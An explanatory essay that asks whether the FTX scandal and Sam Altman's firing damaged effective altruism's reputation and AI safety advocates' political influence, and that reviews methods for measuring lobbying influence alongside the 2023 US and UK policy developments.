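# Did Reputational Damage Reduce the Political Influence of AI Safety?

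## What happened to effective altruism's reputation?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It began among Oxford philosophers in 2009 as a way of choosing charities, and later became a large early source of money and staff for AI safety advocacy, the organised efforts to get governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Two scandals then damaged its reputation. In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by EA's most famous adherent, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. A year later the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many commentators blamed directors with ties to EA. People who follow AI policy still disagree about how these events affected the political influence of AI safety, meaning its advocates' effect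 on what governments discuss, whom they appoint and what they enact.

### From malaria nets to AI

The movement's first institution was Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it to treat charity like a mathematical problem, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) recount in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The standard early recommendation was mosquito nets for sub-Saharan Africa, because they can save lives at very little cost. Followers applied the same reasoning to careers, and some chose "earning to give", taking the best-paid work available and donating the proceeds.

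AI became a higher priority for the movement through longtermism, a doctrine based on the premise that people not yet born count morally as much as people alive today. Trillions of them may live if humanity survives, so extinction would destroy far more than the present generation, and preventing even an unlikely extinction can take priority over fighting malaria. Many in the movement came to think that advanced AI might cause extinction, since very capable systems may not keep following human instructions and values. Outsiders found this odd before any scandal. In *Inside effective altruism*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2022, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru called it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good required working on artificial general intelligence.

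Most of the money for this work came from a couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, relied on Open Philanthropy to choose its grants, and by late 2022 Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to the risks of advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates its AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for the next largest funder, and at about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives reasons other than EA's reputation for the change: the organisation now advises many donors, and outsiders kept confusing it with better-known bodies.

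Like the movement's money, its people moved into AI. Open Philanthropy announced that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then helped to run Open Philanthropy, was giving up the post of co-chief executive to work exclusively on AI. Other effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that many regard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days, although he now denies any link.

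The overlap between effective altruism (EA) and AI safety has also shrunk for reasons that have little to do with embarrassment about EA. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that AI safety had become its own field with independent institutions, and that its student groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. Damage to EA therefore does not automatically damage AI safety, and the two have become more separate each year since 2022.

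Effective altruism had little political standing among voters even before the scandals. Its first candidate for office, Carrick Flynn, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon in 2022, when FTX still appeared solvent. He lost despite $11 million in support from a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. MIT Technology Review found that local people were suspicious of the expensive advertisements and of a candidate few of them had met. One called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

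### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried said he founded FTX to give away nearly everything it earned him. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The fund's priorities included AI, pandemics and "empowering exceptional people".

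FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. That week the FTX Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter, apologising for the many promised grants that the fund would probably never pay (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Some recipients were left short. Others tried to return money before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

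*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million had gone to Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for everyone else. Losing that money hurt small groups that relied on one grant after another, but the sum was modest compared with what Open Philanthropy was already spending from a different fortune. The bigger loss was the future money the field had expected from a second very large funder.

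### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Altman would leave. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* listed the six people who had been on the board: Altman, two other employees (Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever), and three outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement. According to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and she and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research body with roots in the same circles. An OpenAI spokesman had said the week before that none of the directors were effective altruists, a denial The Daily Beast treated as false.

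Within days, critics were blaming effective altruism (EA). Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" then the board had destroyed $80 billion of value ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a commentary titled *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much the movement had contributed, but thought it a safe bet that the affair would make EA less popular. By then Altman's return was already being negotiated. He was reinstated within the week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

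Later evidence weakens the theory that Altman's firing was an EA coup. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to its oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever, who was not known as an effective altruist, confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner has an obvious interest in her account, but the memo is harder to dismiss because Sutskever wrote it before the firing. The only remaining evidence for the coup theory is who sat on the board. Still, the truth may have mattered little to the movement's reputation, since the accusation spread within a week of the firing and the sworn testimony came two and a half years later.

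### How far the movement shrank

Effective altruism's own public dashboards show the effect of FTX's collapse. From its start in 2017 until the collapse, EA Funds, through which individuals give to pools of selected charities, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier. The number of monthly donors was about 10% below its 2022 level at the start of 2023 and about 20% below by September. New Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70%. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150.

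Part of this must be due to lost trust rather than lost money. Donors to EA Funds gave their own money, which the Future Fund's failure did not reduce, though falling technology and cryptocurrency prices may have. The timing also fits. The number of donors usually rises 36% from November to December, but in December 2022, weeks after the bankruptcy, it rose only 6%. In a survey that month, 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis.

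Other figures are harder to attribute to reputational damage. A fall in new pledges or subscribers could reflect smaller recruiting budgets as easily as disgust. Comparisons with 2022 are also skewed because MacAskill published a much-publicised book that summer, which inflated that year's figures. Some numbers at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, dipped in early 2023 but showed no large lasting effect. One of its staff interpreted the overall trend as a return to historically normal growth. That seems too generous for the newsletter and EA Funds, where years of steady growth turned into decline, but fair for the movement's online forum, where activity had been growing at a pace it could hardly have sustained.

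The evidence for 2024 is also harder to interpret because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) deliberately gave growth a low priority that year, according to *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026. *Stewardship* also made lasting growth depend on improving the EA brand, so CEA's leaders evidently believed that the brand had suffered. When CEA did pursue growth in 2025, it reported that engagement with its programmes rose by 20 to 25%, against a target of 7.5 to 10%, after two years of moderate decline. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. CEA was newly promoting these programmes, so the increases reflect its own efforts as well as people's interest. Still, the movement would not have found recruits so easily if its reputation had been ruined.

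Most Americans, meanwhile, had no opinion of effective altruism for the FTX scandal to change. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Some 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2% could give even a loose explanation of it, and 65 to 70% of those viewed it favourably. Within that small group, people who knew of FTX gave EA a lower average rating, about 4.5, than people who did not, who gave it about 5.5. These averages are rough because the group contained only roughly 60 to 110 respondents, and people who remember FTX may differ from others in ways unrelated to the scandal. Awareness of effective altruism was higher among the young, the well paid and graduates of elite universities.

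### Four claims about political influence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the EA brand "toxic" in *Variously Effective Altruism* and says opponents use the label as a political accusation. He mainly blames problems older than the FTX scandal, namely the movement's habit of treating people who decline to join it as bad people and its years of managing its image. His account fits part of the most pessimistic view, which is that the scandals reduced AI safety's influence because EA's bad reputation spread to anyone who warned of catastrophe. But one can accept what he says about the brand and still doubt that the scandals did the harm.

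Others hold that influence grew regardless. They can point to the attention governments gave to AI risk in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, and to the money now coming from AI fortunes. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* relays an August 2026 Financial Times article to that effect. Some of the readiest support comes from critics. Writing from the right, Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, portrays a wealthy global movement seeking influence over AI. Writing from the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says the movement faded briefly after FTX and then came back into the news "in a big way". But critics have reason to make their target look powerful, and a movement can be in the news because it is losing. MacAskill's observation that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum is better support,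 because it explains how the cause could advance while the EA brand did not.

A narrower position is that the damage was real but confined to certain audiences. Jamie Elsey, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, comes nearest to this view. He found that most of the public has not heard of EA, and that among the small group who have, those who know about FTX tend to have a lower opinion of EA. The backlashes MacAskill lists also came from particular groups. The left objected to the association with billionaires, the right to SB 1047 (a Californian AI safety bill), and the technology industry to the firing of Altman. If this position is correct, national polls are nearly useless for measuring the harm, because a few hundred legislative aides, officials and investors could all have turned against EA without changing the results.

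MacAskill is also the main proponent of the claim that the damage worked indirectly, by making advocates timid. After FTX, he writes, the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for the brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He thinks this failed even to help the brand and weakened online debate. During the Trump administration's attacks on the movement that autumn, Olvera (2026) made a related complaint in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that much of EA was not speaking up. Both describe how the movement talks about itself, which is different from how AI safety groups lobby. Mowshowitz agrees that the PR mentality exists and did harm, but he dates it to long before FTX. If he is right, the scandal at most deepened an existing caution.

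## How could one tell whether reputation changed influence?

Claiming that scandal reduced AI safety advocates' influence means comparing what governments did with what they would have done if FTX had stayed solvent and OpenAI's board had kept Altman. Nobody can observe that alternative, known as the counterfactual. Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. By this definition, a group can get everything it asked for without having had any influence, if the government would have acted the same way anyway, and it can lose despite having had considerable influence, if it prevented a worse decision.

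Influence is hard to observe partly because groups exert it in several ways. They lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, and help decide who gets elected or appointed. Some businesses get their way without lobbying, because governments worry about where those businesses will invest. A group that shaped the first draft of a bill may also have no reason to lobby afterwards, so a researcher who studies only the final vote will wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

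### Three ways to measure influence

The most common method in Dür's review is process tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision step by step to establish what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and what ended up in the text. Maria Green Cowles used it to study how the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, influenced the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the single market. Cowles argued that the Round Table helped get the Act passed. Her evidence was that it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and its activity coincided with the revival of European integration. A similar study of AI policy might follow one clause from an advocate's memo to a legislative aide's draft to the statute.

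The record usually has gaps because much lobbying is private. A researcher who finds no record of a meeting may conclude that no influence existed, so Dür expects this method to underestimate influence. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but lobbyists often exaggerate their achievements and officials often deny being swayed. Researchers also lack a standard for judging how influential a group was. One case study found that an oil companies' forum had helped defeat a European compensation fund for oil spills, which it vehemently opposed, but concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

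Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence from process tracing into four tests, according to how much it can prove. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder, but so were many other people. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing to find one weakens it only somewhat. A "straw in the wind" makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, though Collier cautions that social scientists can seldom eliminate a hypothesis conclusively.

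An easier method is to ask insiders who has influence, which political scientists call attributed influence. Respondents can consider every route to influence, including private ones. But their answers measure perceptions, which are often self-serving. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain of the other's power. The problem is probably worse for AI safety. Critics who portray EA as a rich network running AI policy have reason to exaggerate its influence, and so do advocates who raise money on their record. Other advocates fear the EA label and have reason to understate their influence.

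In the third method, preference attainment, researchers compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Vannoni (2026) reports in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the field has recently converged on this method. Researchers can apply it to many decisions using public documents, and it can detect influence that nobody witnessed. But it also attributes results to groups that did not cause them, so Dür expects it to overestimate influence. Researchers also need to know what a group really wanted, and its stated position may be a bargaining position. A simple count of wins can also underestimate influence, since a group that wins only a fifth of its disputes may be winning all the ones it cares about.

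The choice of method can reverse the answer. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. Those with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and other organisations named them as influential more often, but parliament's decisions were slightly less likely to match what they had asked for. Parliament's decisions matched organisations' stated preferences 61% of the time, although more than half of the organisations were never named as influential by other respondents. Someone could therefore choose the measure that supports their preferred theory about AI safety. Dür proposes combining methods whose errors run in opposite directions, although he admits that this takes more work and leaves open what to do when the results conflict.

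### What to count

Six kinds of public record are useful for AI safety. Each has an innocent explanation that a researcher must rule out.

| Indicator | What lost influence would look like | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Governments stop hiring people from AI safety organisations, or dismiss them | A new administration replaces most advisers anyway |
| Meetings and testimony | Officials and committees invite fewer AI safety advocates | Committees change subject, or advocates stop asking |
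| Bills and their content | Fewer bills pass, or sponsors remove the duties aimed at catastrophe | Most bills fail in any year |
| Budgets | Governments cut their AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models | General spending cuts |
| Wording of official documents | "Safety" and "catastrophic risk" disappear from strategies and mandates | An agency renames work that it continues to do |
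| Money | Candidates return donations and donors stay away | The money itself has gone, as FTX's had |

The best evidence that a bad reputation can reduce political access comes from research on companies. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, a management scholar, told Knowledge at Wharton that after a consumer boycott, politicians refunded almost twice as much of a company's campaign money, the company appeared at fewer congressional hearings, and it lost about $167 million in government contracts in a quarter. Her co-author Timothy Werner, interviewed by Brooks in *Q&A*, said the sample contained 203 boycotts and that politicians keep their distance to stop the damage from spilling over to their own reputations. The effect would probably be weaker for an AI safety researcher who never dealt with FTX, who is further from the scandal than a boycotted company is from its boycott.

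An apparent loss of influence may also be a shift to less visible methods. McDonnell and Werner found in *Into the Dark* that boycotted companies' political action committees gave less to campaigns, while their chief executives gave more personally and the companies spent more on lobbying. AI safety groups could similarly remove mentions of EA from their websites or send less conspicuous allies to meetings. A researcher who counted only public appearances by well-known effective altruists would then wrongly conclude that AI safety's influence had collapsed.

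Official documents need similar care. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US agencies. Anyone may submit such a comment, so the number that AI safety groups send measures their effort, not their access. Even a reply from the agency is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

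Spending more on lobbying does not reliably produce results. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Campaigns for new policy usually fail, with or without a scandal, so one defeated AI safety bill is very weak evidence of reputational damage.

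### Why a weak law can be a win or a loss

Suppose advocates want a law requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to undergo independent audits. The legislature instead passes one that only requires them to publish safety plans. This is mostly a defeat compared with what the advocates wanted, but a modest gain compared with having no law. It is a larger gain if the likely alternative was preemption, a federal rule that blocks state laws on the same subject.

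The reversion point is political scientists' term for the policy that would apply if nobody reached a decision. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that judgements of a group's success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point. This matters especially in Washington, where Baumgartner and colleagues found a very strong bias in favour of the status quo. That bias hurts AI safety advocates when they propose a law and helps them when they defend existing state laws against preemption, so blocking preemption is weaker evidence of their influence than passing a comparable law would be.

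The effect of the scandals is the difference between the law that passed and the law that would have passed without them. If a bill with audits had the votes until its sponsors became afraid of being associated with EA, and a weaker law passed instead, then reputation caused a loss, even though the weaker law left advocates better off than before. Similarly, the growth in AI safety's influence since 2022 does not refute the claim of reputational damage, because that influence might have grown more without the scandals.

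### What the damage claim predicts

If the scandals reduced influence, the losses should come after them. This is a hoop test in Collier's sense, which a claim must pass but which doesn't confirm it. An adviser who lost a post in October 2022 did not lose it because of FTX, which collapsed that November. Any loss after the collapse passes, so the test is weak unless the claim specifies a delay. McDonnell's figure for lost contracts covers a single quarter, which suggests that officials can react to bad publicity within months. Someone who blames FTX for a defeat in 2025 therefore needs to explain the delay, for instance that opponents had found a new use for an old scandal.

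If reputational damage reduced influence, the losses should also fall harder on people and bills with EA ties than on similar ones without them. For example, of two equally qualified candidates for a government post, the one who used to work for an EA organisation should do worse. This is the most useful kind of evidence because a change of government or a surge of industry lobbying would often hurt both candidates. But it is hard to find people who are alike in everything else. Effective altruists may hold stronger views about catastrophe than other AI experts, so an official who rejects them may be objecting to those views rather than to their EA ties.

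If reputational damage reduced influence, the loss should also be larger where EA is notorious. Most Americans could not say what effective altruism is, so a test should compare the offices and social circles of people who follow AI closely with similar circles where few know the label. But AI companies do much of their lobbying in the places where EA is best known, so either reputation or lobbying could explain a larger loss in Washington than in a foreign capital.

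Damage should also grow with the volume of attacks. McDonnell and Werner found that boycotts disrupted companies' political ties more when the boycotts attracted more media attention. But a simple correlation between attacks and influence is weak evidence, because opponents have the most reason to attack advocates who are winning. Attacks and influence could therefore rise together even if each attack did some harm.

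Finally, if reputation affected decision-makers' choices, some of their statements should show it. An email in which an official turns down a well-qualified candidate because of EA ties would be nearly conclusive, especially if the official otherwise favoured AI regulation. A speech denouncing effective altruists is much weaker evidence, because a politician who already opposed regulation may just be using the label as an insult. The absence of such statements weakens the claim only a little, because few officials write down that they avoided someone for fear of embarrassment.

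MacAskill claims that FTX made the movement timid. If advocates stopped applying for posts and requesting meetings, their access would fall even though nobody turned them away. To test this claim, a researcher would have to compare how often advocates asked with how often they were refused.

One defeat can also have several causes. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier draws on work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. A confounder is a concurrent cause, such as a new president, that could produce the outcome blamed on reputation. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, Baumgartner's research linked large reforms far more often to a change in the White House than to donations or hired lobbyists. But an incoming administration might oppose AI regulation on principle and also use EA's reputation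 to discredit particular people, in which case both the election and the scandal would have contributed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Difference-in-differences is a method for removing the effects of causes that influence two groups equally. In a hypothetical country, states pass AI safety rules to prevent catastrophe and AI discrimination rules to prevent biased decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. A scandal then hits the movement behind the safety rules. The numbers below are invented.

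| Rules passed | Two years before the scandal | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| AI discrimination | 8 | 18 | +10 |

Looking only at the first row, one would conclude that the scandal did no harm, since the states passed more safety rules after it. But discrimination rules, which the scandal did not touch, show how fast AI rules were spreading anyway. The estimated effect is the change for safety minus the change for discrimination:

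(10 − 4) − (18 − 8) = 6 − 10 = −4

So without the scandal, the movement would have won four more rules. Let *c* be the effect of a surge of public interest in AI on each kind of rule, and *s* the effect of the scandal on safety rules. Safety rules change by *c* + *s* and discrimination rules by *c*, so subtracting the second change from the first leaves *s*, whatever the size of *c*.

The subtraction gives the scandal's effect only if the number of rules of each kind would have grown equally without the scandal. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if something besides the scandal affects only one kind. Suppose AI companies lobbied against safety rules, stopped four of them and left discrimination rules alone. The table would look the same even though the scandal had no effect.

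The method also assumes that the scandal did not affect the comparison group. If the scandal discredited AI regulation in general and prevented three discrimination rules as well, public interest would have added 13 rules of each kind without it, so the scandal prevented seven safety rules rather than four. If legislators instead turned from safety to discrimination because of the scandal, the estimate of the harm would be too high.

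The conclusion can even depend on whether an analyst counts rules or measures percentage growth. In this example, the number of safety rules grew by a factor of 2.5 and the number of discrimination rules by a factor of 2.25. An analyst who expected equal percentage growth would conclude from the same table that the scandal did no damage.

Researchers often check whether the exposed group and the comparison group followed similar trends before the event, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a difference. For FTX there is almost nothing to check, because legislators had written hardly any AI safety bills before November 2022. Standard methods of calculating uncertainty also perform poorly when few groups are exposed to the event, and here only one movement was. Counting more of that movement's bills would not help much, because the same scandal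 could hurt all of them.

One also cannot compare American states that had the scandal with states that did not, because news of FTX reached every state at once. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025) note in *Choosing an analytic approach* that a federal policy imposed on all states simultaneously may leave no comparison group for the same reason. One can still compare AI safety with other causes, compare its influence across countries and periods, and compare individual bills, such as California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Stone and colleagues suggest choosing comparison cases with similar characteristics. For bills, that means looking for the same legislature, similar provisions and the same opponents, with EA ties as the main difference.

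## Why did AI safety gain ground in the year after FTX collapsed?

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Within a year, AI safety advocates' main concern had appeared in a presidential order and an international declaration, and Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to test advanced models. Because the two events came so close together, nobody can observe how officials would have treated the advocates if FTX had collapsed and ChatGPT had not been released. But one can trace what advocates contributed at each step and how officials treated people with EA ties.

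### From open letters to Senate forums

The campaign became public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for specialised regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks on AI-generated content and official tracking of large computing facilities. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading lab paused.

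The one-sentence extinction-risk statement of 30 May began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, this time, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

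Advocates clearly contributed to the statement, since a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety wrote it and recruited the signatories. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. The organisers showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the labs. The centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022, according to Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

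Altman testified in the Senate in May that AI needed regulation, and he supported licences for developers of the most capable models. Advocates were pressing for licences too. In April Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. At a Senate hearing in September, the Republican senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Two senators, one from each party, included licensing in a plan for legislation, but Congress never enacted it.

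Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held nine closed forums on AI between September and December. The eighth, on 6 December, covered "doomsday scenarios". Miller (2023) recounts in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that Schumer opened by asking all 17 participants for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took part, as did sceptics such as the investor Andrew Ng. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

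The forum took place less than three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman, so Schumer evidently did not find the subject too embarrassing to discuss. But he had put "doomsday scenarios" on his list of topics in June, and dropping a planned session is more conspicuous than never scheduling one. We therefore can't infer much from the forum about what he would have chosen after the board crisis.

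### The commitments and the executive order

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised security testing, protection for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), watermarking and public reports on their systems' capabilities and limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, had previously advised Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on technology policy. Leaders at three or more of the seven companies had signed the extinction statement in May, which is the most visible link between the commitments and AI safety advocacy.

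Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and it remained in force until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten security. Each company had to tell the government about:

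- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had already chosen to run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

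Until the department set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum speed would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run slower and would take longer.

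Companies therefore had to inform the government, but they did not need its permission to train or release a model. That was much less than the licences Alstott and Altman had wanted. Watermarking and the tracking of computing power had been on the pause letter's list, but this overlap is only weak evidence of the letter's influence, a "straw in the wind" in Collier's terms, because the White House had its own reasons for some of these measures. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that fake images and voice cloning led Biden to prioritise labelling. He also thought that the government had acted too late on social media, and he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Aides told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that Barack Obama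 had helped draft it.

The claim that advocates shaped the order rests mainly on reporting about RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* cites a Politico article that described RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements. One of them, Sella Nevo, replied that neither he nor the centre he ran was directly involved, and that the rules on model weights had already appeared in the July commitments. But he was speaking for one of RAND's smallest centres. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND in 2022, so they probably had the contacts to influence the order. They had made those contacts before FTX collapsed, so their access in 2023 shows only that the scandal did not destroy existing relationships.

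### Bletchley and the two institutes

Britain went further than the United States in bringing people with EA ties into government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. His government put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, as Hillebrandt pointed out in a forum comment. According to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce's members included Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and David Krueger, a researcher who had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies.

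On 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement word for word in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. This is the clearest case in 2023 of a head of government repeating advocates' words. Yet in the same speech he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Advocates had at least helped persuade him to take the risk seriously and pay for research, but they had not secured any legal duty on companies.

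On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. They resolved to keep cooperating on these risks, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They also agreed to develop risk-based policies, which could differ by country, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. The declaration was not legally binding, but it helped advocates because the United States and China had both endorsed a warning that many people had regarded as science fiction a year earlier.

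The taskforce became the British institute. NIST created the American one as part of Biden's order, according to *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a Daily Beast article hostile to the advocates. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

### Demand for anyone who understood AI

One explanation for these gains is that ChatGPT made officials so eager for expertise that they did not care about FTX, or did not ask. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between Akash and hath, provides the most detailed evidence. Akash, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, sent a mass email to congressional technology staff and had 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. Many staffers asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some shared work their offices were drafting, and two introductions led to members of Congress. Akash doubted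 that an email about any other issue would have produced so many meetings.

These offices readily agreed to meet, but their interest was often limited. Only about a tenth were considering taking the lead on legislation, and Akash counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* warned that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Another recalled that people in government suddenly began asking for concrete policy ideas after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which supports the demand explanation more directly because the officials did the asking.

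The resistance Akash describes came from other advocates. One prominent person in AI governance asked Akash not to go, and rumours spread that the trip was a solo venture. Washington's AI safety community feared that clumsy newcomers would spoil existing efforts. People who had spent years building relationships would have had that worry without any scandal, though it might partly reflect the timidity MacAskill blames on FTX. In the meetings, Akash introduced the Center for AI Safety, not effective altruism, and seldom stressed loss of control. The meetings therefore show that staffers would meet with an AI safety group, but are weaker evidence of how they would have received someone with an EA label.

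Politico reported that by October 2023, each of the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Supporters and critics Politico interviewed agreed that the network had grown largely because Washington lacked staff with technical knowledge. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a Georgetown University technology think tank by 2021. So when demand for technical knowledge surged in 2023, AI safety advocates already had trained people and institutions in place. FTX's bankruptcy and the disgust it caused had not removed them.

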